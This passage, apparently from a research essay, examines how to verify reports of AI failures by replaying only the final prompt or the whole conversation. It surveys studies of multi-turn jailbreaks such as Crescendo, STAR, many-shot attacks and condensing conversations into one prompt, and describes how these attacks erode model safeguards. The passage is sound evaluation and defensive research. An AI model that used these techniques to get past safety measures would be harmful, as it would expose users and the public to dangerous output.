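A developer could measure the difference between full-history and final-prompt replays without knowing in advance which reports are genuine. It would replay every report from a given period both ways, including those it had rejected. Both replays would use the same model version, number of runs and threshold. The runs would be in mixed order, and the judge would not know which replay had produced an answer. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) uses a similar design for agents, with three recorded-prefix replays and three reruns from the start for each of 536 failures.

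For the 200 reports in the example, the audit would give roughly these results under the 5-of-10 rule:

| | Final-prompt replay confirms | Final-prompt replay does not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Full-history replay confirms | 40 | 76 |
| Full-history replay does not confirm | 0 | 84 |

The 76 and the 0 count the *discordant pairs*, the reports on which the replays disagree. The other 124 reports don't affect which replay confirms more, so McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the discordant pairs. If b reports pass only with full history and c pass only with the final prompt, its basic statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a large value is hard to explain by chance. The audit should publish b and c separately, because if each were 20, the two rules would confirm the same number of reports but disagree about 40 of them.

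Testing each report both ways also reduces the number of reports needed. In 40 comparisons of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired design typically needed less than half as many test items as an unpaired one. The audit might still have to be large. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a comparison on 200 items, with 35 discordant pairs, in which a difference had to be at least 8.3 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. At the same rate of disagreement, an audit would need about 1,500 reports to detect a three-point difference.

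The developer would then have to check its logs to see which of the 76 reports described real conversations. In the example, this check removes the 17 invented reports, leaving 99 genuine failures confirmed with full history and 40 confirmed with the final prompt alone. The audit can establish little more than this ratio. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* that a trial which verifies only positive results can't determine what share of all disease a test finds, but it can estimate how much one test finds relative to another.

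Failures that neither replay reproduces go undetected. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes the same problem for patients whom both screening tests miss and no doctor later diagnoses. If the inbox also held 50 genuine failures that depended on hidden memory, the ratio of failures found by final-prompt replay to those found by full-history replay would still be 40 to 99. But final-prompt replay would have found only 27% of the genuine failures, and full-history replay 66%.

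Reporters who drop out could distort even the ratio. In a cervical screening trial that van de Ven and colleagues reanalyzed, more women withdrew when they were assigned the more burdensome test first, and those women may have been at higher risk. Full-history replay is more burdensome for reporters because they have to hand over a whole private conversation. If the people with the longest or most personal histories refuse, the audit will miss some of the failures it was meant to find.

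## Experiments on conversation history

Without such an audit, the evidence on r and q has to come from experiments. The simplest ones compare how often single prompts and whole conversations get past a model's safeguards. But to learn how much a final-prompt replay would miss, researchers have to change only what came before the last request.

### Single-turn and multi-turn test suites

In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. For some models, attacks succeeded much more often in conversations than with single prompts, and for others much less often.

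| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
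| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

GPT-5.4's failure rate was nine times as high in conversations as on single prompts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of the single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models. GPT-5.4 therefore ranked far ahead of Nova 2 Lite on single-turn scores but behind it on multi-turn scores.

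Random variation is unlikely to explain differences this large. If Cisco divided the attacks evenly among the models, each model faced about 466 attacks across about 97 conversations. Attacks within one conversation may tend to succeed or fail together, so a cautious reader could count each conversation as a single trial. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would then have a margin of error of about 9 points, well below the 22-point rise.

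The two Grok rows come from the same model and differ only in whether reasoning was on. With reasoning on, the model works through a problem before it answers, and its multi-turn rate was about half as high. A verifier who replayed every turn of a failed conversation under the other setting could easily fail to reproduce the failure.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because it sells AI Defense, a security product for companies that use AI. In its summary of the report, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, to filters and monitoring, and says that the findings are meant to inform products such as AI Defense. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the design, although Conley and Chang are fairly open about its limits. They call the analysis "comparative rather than causal", and they prominently report the Nova results, which don't fit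 the idea that conversations are always more dangerous.

The conversations in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), the 2024 collection of attacks that work over several turns, run from 2 to 34 turns. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested them on later models in *MultiBreak*. With one attempt per conversation, the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 40% of the time according to one automated judge and 70% according to another.

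Song and colleagues also built a much larger collection of their own, with 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns covering 2,665 harmful goals. They had language models write attacks, tested them on other models, and used the successful ones to train the attack-writing models further. A separate system then wrote single-turn attacks for the same goals. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap widened with more turns. In the five subject areas where single prompts did worst, six-turn attacks raised the success rate by as much as 44.8%.

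### Why these gaps do not measure replay loss

A final-prompt replay reruns one failure without its earlier turns. The comparisons above are between different groups of attacks, so the gaps they show reflect both the effect of history and any other differences between the groups.

In Cisco's test, the single prompts and the conversations used different lists of subjects. The single prompts succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. The conversations' success rate ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, so a different mix of subjects could move the overall rate by tens of points without any change in the effect of history. Cisco's team also chose prompts partly because they tended to succeed, and the Nova models may have a weakness that many of the single prompts exploit.

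MultiBreak removes part of this problem by using the same harmful goals on both sides, but its conversations had an advantage because they had already worked against a set of models. The 44.8% figure is also biased because Song and colleagues chose the subject areas with the lowest single-turn scores. Some of those scores were probably low by chance, so a second test of any kind would have tended to produce higher ones.

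The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on automated multi-turn attacks, counts an attack as successful only if it works on the last turn, because counting a success on any turn would give one attack several chances. Suppose a request works 5% of the time with no history. Seven independent tries would succeed at least once about 30% of the time, so a seven-turn attack could appear six times as effective as a single prompt even if the earlier turns had no influence. Repeating a whole conversation also raises the measured rate. In MultiBreak's tests on a small DeepSeek model, the success rate according to one judge was 27% with one attempt at each scripted attack and 78% with ten.

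In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of attempts and the choice of judge can distort a comparison. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. With its original settings, each attack could take up to 50 exchanges with the model, and its own judge decided what counted as a success. The team then limited every attack to 10 exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also rescored the answers, counting a success only when three judges agreed. The table gives the attack success rates against GPT-5.

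| Attack | Original settings | Limited search | Three judges agree | Limited search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack lost 70 points, more than the largest gap in Cisco's comparison. Foot-In-The-Door fell from second to last, and Crescendo rose from last to second. All five attacks are multi-turn and the target was always GPT-5, so these changes don't reflect a difference between single prompts and conversations. A study that gives its multi-turn attacks more search or a more lenient judge than its single-turn attacks can produce a large gap that isn't caused by history.

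Using one judge for everything does not solve the problem, because a judge can work well for one model's answers and poorly for another's. For MultiBreak's attacks on the small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard, a model trained to spot unsafe text, marked 83% as successful, while a GPT judge marked only 27%. Human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of a sample of those answers and with the GPT judge on 13%, but Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the answers that the humans considered harmless. On GPT-4.1-mini's answers, the GPT judge agreed with the humans 91% of the time, compared with 79% for Llama Guard.

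Averages can also hide how few kinds of attack depend on the conversation. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that authorize payments, compares attacks in single-turn and multi-turn form. Forged-receipt attacks led to 1 forbidden transfer in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. False claims of authority led to 5 in 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 in 17,666 multi-turn attempts, and success rates for the other types hardly changed. The paper draws no general conclusion about multi-turn attacks because the rise came from one technique in one cluster of sessions. At another level of the same benchmark, the agent made the transfer on the first turn in 51.6% of 3,408 multi-turn cases, so no earlier turn contributed to those transfers.

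Despite these problems, GPT-5.4's ninefold increase may well come largely from the effect of earlier turns. But Cisco's data don't show whether the 22-point gap is larger or smaller than the share of real failures that a final-prompt replay would fail to reproduce. Researchers could measure that share directly by running the successful conversations through a paired test like the audit described earlier.

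### The same request after a different history

Li, Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of history in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (ICML, 2026). The paper describes STAR, an automated attack that builds up a role-playing conversation over as many as seven turns. The researchers altered the history of these conversations in several ways and put the same final request to the model each time. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance.

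| Change to the history | Effect on compliance with the same final request |
|---|---|
| Put the earlier scenes in random order | Much lower |
| Cut each scene to 30% or 50% of its length | Lower |
| Keep only the last scene or the last two | Lower, and lower with two scenes than with one |
| Insert a refusal at the beginning, middle or end | Lower, especially when the refusal came late |
| Replace the first scene with a firm refusal | Lower, with one of the strongest effects |

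Since the final request never changed, the differences must come from the history. This is direct evidence that r can exceed q. Jordan's experiment with opinion questions, described earlier, used the same logic. When the messages were in random order, the model received all the same text but complied less. A verifier who rebuilds a conversation from a reporter's notes, or from screenshots in the wrong order, may therefore get a lower reproduction rate even with every message present.

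More surprisingly, keeping two scenes of the history produced less compliance than keeping one, so restoring more of the conversation does not always bring the test closer to the original conditions. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle turns act as noise once the opening is removed. That is only a guess, but it gives verifiers good reason to restore the whole history or state which part they left out.

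A model can score below 5 without becoming more cautious, because the judge gives the top score only to an answer that completely fulfils the request. Cutting or shuffling the history may remove details the model needs to write such an answer, and a confusing story may lead to a confused reply. The inserted refusals are better evidence of a change in safety behavior, because they leave the existing text in place and add one message.

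They also show how a reporter could mislead a verifier without inventing much. If the model refused at turn 12 and the reporter deleted that refusal from the transcript, the failure would probably be easier to reproduce than it was to produce. Similarly, when the model refuses, STAR replaces the refusal in the stored history with neutral text before continuing. An ordinary chat would usually keep the refusal, so STAR's success rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user would see these failures.

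In a separate experiment on Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues removed the accumulated history and turned the attack into a series of single-turn requests. They report that this lowered the failure rate by 25.5%, the largest fall from removing any one part of the attack, but they don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative fall. The full attack succeeded on 94% of the requests in the benchmark, so without history it would have succeeded on 68.5% if they mean points and about 70% if they mean a relative fall.

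A final-prompt replay would not necessarily have confirmed seven in ten of the original failures. The attack without history could still make several attempts, and a success on any of them counted. Its later requests may also have differed from those in the full attack, because STAR normally writes each request in response to the conversation so far. The experiment shows that history made this attack stronger, but that much of its strength came from other sources.

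Some of that other strength came from how STAR words its prompts. Removing the invented role that frames the conversation lowered the failure rate by 17.8%. Measurements inside Llama 3 8B also suggest this. Li and colleagues tracked, turn by turn, a pattern in the model's internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. It measured 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 by the third. Nearly all of the drop came with the first turn, before a long history had built up.

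STAR includes the role and the accumulated history inside each new prompt, so a verifier who copied the entire last prompt into a fresh session might restore most of the context without realizing it. The history test shows that earlier text can cause a failure, but how much context a final-prompt replay loses depends on where that text is stored.

Another limitation is that the main experiments used models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 3 models. The direction of the effect may well hold for newer models, but there is no reason to expect the same size.

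### Context in one message or over many turns

Two well-known attacks from 2024 show why where the context appears matters more than how long it is. Anil, Durmus and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker shows the model many invented exchanges where an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks the real question. The attack succeeds more often as the number of examples grows.

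These examples can all go in one long message. A verifier who copies that message into a fresh session then restores everything the failure depends on, so q equals r and final-prompt replay loses nothing. The failure depends on a lot of context but isn't stateful, because all of that context is in the last prompt. A reporting form that cuts off long text could still lose some of that context. If a developer sent the same examples as separate earlier turns, replaying only the last message would remove all of them.

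Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced Crescendo in the same year. This attack spreads its context over the conversation, starting with harmless questions and moving step by step toward the forbidden subject. The attacker writes each message in response to the model's replies, so the last message may depend heavily on something the model wrote earlier. If that message asks the model to expand on its previous answer, it refers to nothing when sent in a fresh session.

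If a verifier reruns the conversation from the start, the recorded messages may not fit the model's new replies, as in the lunch case. If the verifier writes new messages to fit those replies, the rerun tests whether the attack method works again rather than whether the reported conversation fails again. Full-history replay avoids both problems.

Crescendo's success rate does not measure how many of its successes depend on the earlier turns. In Cisco's test, attacks that escalated gradually, as Crescendo does, succeeded 20.04% of the time across the 15 models, the lowest rate of the five main strategies. Role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. Some of the successful escalations may have ended with a message that would have worked by itself, as Wei and colleagues found for more than half of successful two-turn attacks.

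### Earlier mistakes without an attacker

History can also cause failures that nobody is trying to cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a very simple task lasting many turns. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. Most models made almost no mistakes on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the chance of a run without mistakes fell below 50% even for Qwen3-32B, the best in the first group of models.

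Long tasks would produce some failures even if history had no effect. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. For p = 0.99 that is 69 steps. So a mistake late in a long conversation may have had the same small chance of occurring at every turn. It is stateful only if something earlier made it more likely.

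To find out whether earlier mistakes have that effect, Sinha and colleagues filled the earlier turns with invented answers in the model's usual format, made a chosen share of them wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. For example, if the true total is 40 but the history gives 45, and the next word is worth 7, then 52 is correct.

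Some very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The conversation was equally long in each case, so length alone cannot explain the fall. Larger models handled long conversations better, but their size did not prevent earlier mistakes from lowering their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text may continue a pattern of wrong answers.

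Replaying only the final prompt would be useless here, since the last message is just a word and a fresh session has no list or total. Shortening the history can also mislead a verifier. When the team limited the Gemma 3 12B model's context to the most recent turns, it performed better because the context contained fewer of its own mistakes. This is a sensible fix for an engineer to try, but in verification it could hide the failure that a user reported.

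Reasoning made a large difference. Qwen3 models that reason before answering maintained stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by trial and error may have geared these models more toward solving the task than continuing the text. They also note that the software removes the models' earlier reasoning from the history, so earlier turns may affect each new answer less. The team read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to their earlier answers.

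### Whether newer models still show the effect

Later experiments suggest that reasoning has reduced but not eliminated the influence of earlier mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on hard problems, first with no solutions attached and then with one or two wrong ones. The models were told to check the attached solutions before writing their own. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one wrong solution was attached to problems from four mathematics competitions.

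| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.6 | −5.8 | +1.2 | −6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0 | −3.9 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −34.4 | −33.2 | −27.0 | −38.1 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little accuracy, and some of their small changes may be due to chance, because each set contained only 10 to 21 problems. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, also reasons before answering but lost more than half of its accuracy on all four sets, so a reasoning step is not enough by itself to prevent the loss. When Cheng and colleagues stated outright that the attached solution was wrong, the open models they tested still did worse on most tasks than with no attachment.

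The wrong solutions in this experiment came from other models and were in the same prompt as the question. A final-prompt replay would therefore keep them, as it would the examples in a many-shot attack. The experiment is good evidence about how models handle mistakes in the current prompt, but weaker evidence about what happens when a model made the mistakes itself several turns earlier.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested that situation more directly in *Pigeonholing*. They begin with a familiar experience in which a chatbot keeps offering the same faulty fix for a piece of code, and the user gives up, opens a new session and gets a solution that works. To reproduce this, they asked a model a question, inserted a wrong answer as the assistant's reply and asked the same question again. They compared the result with the model's performance on the question alone, which is what a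 final-prompt replay would measure.

In another version, the user suggested the wrong answer while asking the question. That suggestion is part of the last message, so a final-prompt replay would include it. Both versions can lead to the same wrong answer, but only the one with the assistant's earlier reply produces a stateful failure.

Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mistakes in the context lowered performance by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. The mathematics test used 43 problems about shapes, with 50 answers to each. The coding test used 50 problems that the model had failed on its first try, so its result applies more to hard problems than to everyday programming. In smaller open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

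These losses are much larger than those Cheng and colleagues found for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and differences in the set-ups may explain why. Nam and colleagues did not tell the models that the earlier answers needed checking. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and the team limited how long Gemini 2.5 Pro could think. The models and problems also differed, so the two papers don't show which of these factors matters most.

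This result creates a practical problem for anyone checking reports. Suppose a user complains that a chatbot kept returning broken code through five attempts. A verifier who sends the last question to a fresh session is doing what the user would do to fix the problem. The verifier may well get working code and close the report, even though the user described the failure accurately.

The effect also appears in more recent models. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that editing the recorded history of an unfinished agent task changed how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed it, even when the files and data stayed the same.

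## Whether a long failing conversation can be reduced to one prompt

Reproducing a failure that first appeared after a long conversation may take only part of that conversation. If reporters could usually cut the conversation down to one message that still triggers the failure, a single-turn standard would give them some extra work but exclude few real failures. Experiments on attacks give this argument considerable support, but conversations that lead to ordinary mistakes seem much harder to shorten.

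### Minimal test cases in ordinary software

The idea that a good bug report is a short one comes from software debugging. In *test-case minimization*, a programmer removes part of the input that made a program fail, runs the program again, and puts the part back only if the failure disappears. The programmer then repeats this with other parts. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt automated this search in 2002 with a method called delta debugging. They reduced a sequence of 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to 3 that still crashed it, and 896 lines of a web page to the single line that caused the failure.

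Final-prompt replay can resemble minimization, but it omits the step that makes minimization safe, which is restoring any part that the failure needs. A verifier who sends only the last message removes everything before it at once and, if the failure disappears, may treat that as evidence against the report. In the lunch case, a minimizer would probably discard the restaurant search but keep turn 2, which contains the rule about email.

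Minimization is also harder with chat models because their answers vary, so the minimizer has to test each cut several times. A shorter input can trigger a different bug from the original. Programmers can often detect this by comparing error messages, but two bad chatbot answers may look alike despite having different causes.

### How many of its messages an attack needs

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues tried shortening jailbreaks by cutting messages from the beginning. They took a successful attack of j queries, sent only the last k of them in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. The *effective horizon*, H, is the smallest number of queries that recovers the original result:

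H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε }

Here v is the score that an automated judge gave the original answer, ṽₖ is the score after sending only the last k queries, and ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as recovery. Dividing H by j gives a ratio for comparing attacks of different lengths. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed all its queries.

| Attack method | Queries in the attack | Average ratio | Attacks that needed only the last query |
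|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 2 | 0.73 | About 54% |
| TROJail | 2 | 0.68 | About 64% |
| X-Teaming (111 attacks) | 5 | 0.51 | At most 61% |

The last column follows from the averages. A two-query attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1. If a share s needed only the last query, then 0.5s + (1 − s) = 0.73, which gives s = 0.54. The other 46% needed both queries, as did 36% of TROJail's attacks. The five-query attacks needed about 2.6 queries on average. That average doesn't give the exact share that needed only one query, but the share can be at most 61%, which assumes that all the others needed all five.

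This is strong evidence that attacks contain unnecessary history, but replaying only the final prompt would still fail to reproduce at least 39% of the five-query attacks. Keeping the last two or three messages would probably work much better and take little extra effort.

Replaying only the final prompt may confirm a smaller share of attacks than these figures suggest. The effective horizon is undefined when even the full set of queries fails to recover the original score, and Wei and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If 20 of every 100 two-query X-Teaming attacks could not be reproduced even with both queries, the last query alone would reproduce 54% of the remaining 80, or about 43 of the original 100.

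Each shortened attack also seems to have been replayed only once, since the paper suggests repeated replays as a future improvement. A result of 54% could mean that the last query always works for 54% of attacks and never for the rest, or that it has a 54% chance of working for every attack. Under the 5-of-10 rule, replaying the final prompt would confirm 54% of the attacks in the first case and about 72% in the second.

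Whether a failure can be reduced to one prompt also depends on the score the verifier requires. In one five-query attack, the last query alone produced an answer that scored 4 out of 5, and the last two together produced a 5. Wei and colleagues therefore record an effective horizon of 2, but a verifier who accepted a 4 would have confirmed the failure from the last query alone.

The ratios come from only two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. A related experiment on newer models suggests that extra history can make an attack less likely to succeed. The team resumed failed X-Teaming attacks from their most successful turn, keeping either all the earlier queries or only those needed to recover that turn's score. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack success rate rose from 13.8% to 25.1% with all the queries and to 33.9% with the shorter set. A verifier who trims a conversation may therefore see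 a failure more often than the reporter did.

### Finding a failure and repeating it

Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker may need a query to discover an attack but not to repeat it. For example, the attacker may learn from the model's first three replies what to ask in the fourth and fifth queries. The attacker can then repeat the attack using only those two queries.

Their experiments on training attackers support this distinction. The original method gave every query in a successful attack equal credit for the result. Giving no credit to the queries before the effective horizon made the trained attackers do worse in four of nine tests. Giving those queries 10 to 30% of the usual credit, depending on the model under attack, raised success rates in all nine, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The attackers apparently still learned something useful from the early queries.

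A short version of a failing conversation works well for bug bounties, which mostly need to reproduce failures. Benchmarks are meant to discover failures, and a benchmark made of single prompts may never include the two queries that an attacker worked out over five turns, even though anyone could repeat the attack once those queries were known. The effective horizon is therefore weak evidence of how many failures single-turn benchmarks miss.

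### Rewriting a conversation as one prompt

Wei and colleagues kept the wording of each query, but a reporter can also write a new message that contains the important context. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *M2S*, tested this on Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, the collection of 537 conversations described earlier. They used three automatic methods to combine the user's messages into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. The table gives attack success rates.

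| Model | Original conversation | Each rewrite alone | Best of the three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper emphasizes the best-of-three results, which exceed the original rates by up to 17.5 percentage points, but those results give each attack three chances instead of one. Taken individually, the rewrites did better than the original conversations in 6 of 12 comparisons and worse in the other 6, with an average gain of about 2 points. Even so, many attacks that people had developed over several turns worked about as well after simple automatic rewriting into a single prompt.

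The overall success rates don't show how many of the attacks that worked as conversations also worked as single prompts. On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded in 71.5% of cases and the most successful rewrite in 85.8% of the same cases, so that rewrite must have preserved at least 80% of the original successes. On Llama 3 70B, the least successful rewrite could have preserved as few as 39%. Ha and colleagues also found that some tactics depended on the conversation, such as pushing the model to carry on after it had refused.

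These results support asking a reporter to condense a failing conversation into one prompt. The experiment did not test sending only the last message, so the results don't support verifying a failure that way. Both checks use one prompt in a fresh session, but they can give opposite results on the same failure. If the last message is "yes, do that one", a reporter who condenses the conversation can explain what "that one" was, but a verifier who sends only the last message leaves that out.

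Condensing a conversation also requires skill and repeated access to the model. A security researcher can try several versions and submit one that reproduces the failure. A customer whose assistant deleted the wrong files may not know which earlier turn mattered, and may reasonably not want to trigger the deletion again to find out.

### Whether the condensed prompt shows the same failure

A prompt that produces a bad answer doesn't necessarily reproduce the original failure. Ha and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The condensed prompts often still got past the model's safeguards, but in 10 of 12 comparisons they drew answers with the full score of 1 less often than the original conversations did. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations led to a full score, compared with 15.6 to 22.9% of the condensed prompts.

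A product's filters may also treat the two versions differently. Llama Guard 3 failed to flag 66.1% of the original conversations but only 56.6 to 58.5% of the individual rewrites. A company that screens incoming messages with such a filter might therefore block the condensed version of a conversation it had let through.

In the lunch case, condensing would probably hide the failure. The reporter might write that she had asked the assistant never to send email without permission, that it had drafted an invitation, and that the invitation now looked good. The model would read the rule and the approval a sentence apart. If the original failure happened because the rule was 28 turns back, or because compaction had dropped it, the condensed prompt is a much easier test.

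A repair could make a model refuse the condensed prompt without changing how it behaves in the long conversation. A company that accepts condensed reports should therefore also ask for the original transcript and test the repair on both.

### Ordinary mistakes that disappear in one message

Jailbreaks are unusual because the user wants the bad answer and can choose words that produce it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which the user wants a correct answer. It splits each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, into small pieces. In one problem, the user first asks how long a boy will need to get ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only in later turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

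A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per turn. For comparison, the team also sent all the pieces as a list in one message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived over several turns. When it all arrived in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so combining the pieces removed about seven-eighths of the loss. The paper's results for each model support these figures, averaging to the same 39% loss and to 95.8% retained.

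If someone reports a wrong answer from such a conversation, a verifier who asks for one clear prompt with all the relevant facts and runs it will often get a correct answer. Replaying only the last message would be even less useful, since that message may contain just one fact, such as that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

A further test on four of the tasks comes closer to isolating the effect of history. The simulated user revealed the pieces one at a time, then restated all of them in a final message.

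| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in a fresh chat | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message in a fresh chat | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces restated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the complete list of facts came at the end of a long chat than when it came in a fresh one, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. The two messages were not identical, because the one in the long chat also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, but most of the gap is hard to explain without the chat history.

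Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a complete answer too early, filled in missing facts with guesses and then relied on those guesses. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that the models can do the task but misunderstand what the user wants. The two explanations could lead to different fixes, but the difference matters less to a verifier because in both cases the failure depends on how the conversation unfolded.

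Even repeating the whole conversation may not reproduce the mistake. When the information came over several turns, the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Laban and colleagues report that about 30 points of variation remained even at temperature zero, because small early differences grew over later turns. They advise users who are stuck to start a new chat with all their requirements in one message, which would also remove many of the failures a verifier is looking for.

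The simulated users revealed exactly one fact per turn, which real users don't usually do, and the researchers describe the experiment as a stress test. They suspect it underestimates how often models get lost in practice, because real users also change their minds, misunderstand terms and leave out information. But it could overstate the problem for people who give most of the important facts at the start.

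### Replications in 2026

Newer models still perform worse over several turns, though the size of the loss varies a good deal. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports losses of at least 31% before special training, which closed 75 to 100% of the gap. This suggests developers can largely repair the problem, at least on the tasks tested.

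Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller effect when they asked ten models questions that required several connected facts. Performance fell by 17% when the models answered from memory, by 16.3% when they could use a search system that received only the user's latest message, and by 11.7% when that system received all the user's messages so far. Without search, putting all the clues in one message preserved 94.3% of performance for the largest model in each family, which is close to Laban's figure.

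When systems could search, rewriting the question sometimes caused much of the loss even before any conversation. The new wording led some systems to retrieve different documents. Condensing a conversation with a chatbot that searches the web into one prompt may therefore change the evidence the model retrieves as well as the history.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the original comparison on five models. Scores fell by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 19 to 22 for three older models. The team then kept every user message but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

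Both figures matter for a verifier who receives only the user's side of a conversation. About half of the failures disappeared when the model's replies were removed, even though all the user's words remained. Some successes also became failures without the replies, which shows that earlier replies can help. Shorter context doesn't seem to explain the result, because in a sample of 264 conversations, replacing the replies with filler of the same length raised scores by almost exactly as much as replacing them with one word.

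Some of the corrections were probably due to chance, since a second attempt at a failed task sometimes succeeds anyway. The team didn't compare these results with replays of the unchanged history. In a related experiment, it ran 60 of its most influential edits three times each at temperature zero, and only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

### Which parts of an ordinary conversation to keep

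Ordinary failures seem less likely than attacks to survive being condensed into one prompt. Ha and colleagues' rewrites worked about as often as the original jailbreaks, while Laban and colleagues' one-message versions removed most of the mistakes. This is probably because a jailbreak depends largely on what the user wrote, which a reporter can move into a new prompt, while many ordinary mistakes depend on what the model wrote. The comparison is indirect because the experiments used different tasks and scoring. Ha and colleagues also wanted to preserve the failure, whereas Laban and colleagues were testing whether the models could succeed.

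Keeping only the last few turns may also work less well for ordinary failures. Li, Li and colleagues studied 157 conversations in which a model gave a wrong final answer to a task it had solved from a single message. They replaced one earlier reply at a time and let the model continue from there with the same user messages. Changing a single reply produced a correct answer in 76 of the conversations. The size of the effect had almost no relation to how far the changed reply was from the final message.

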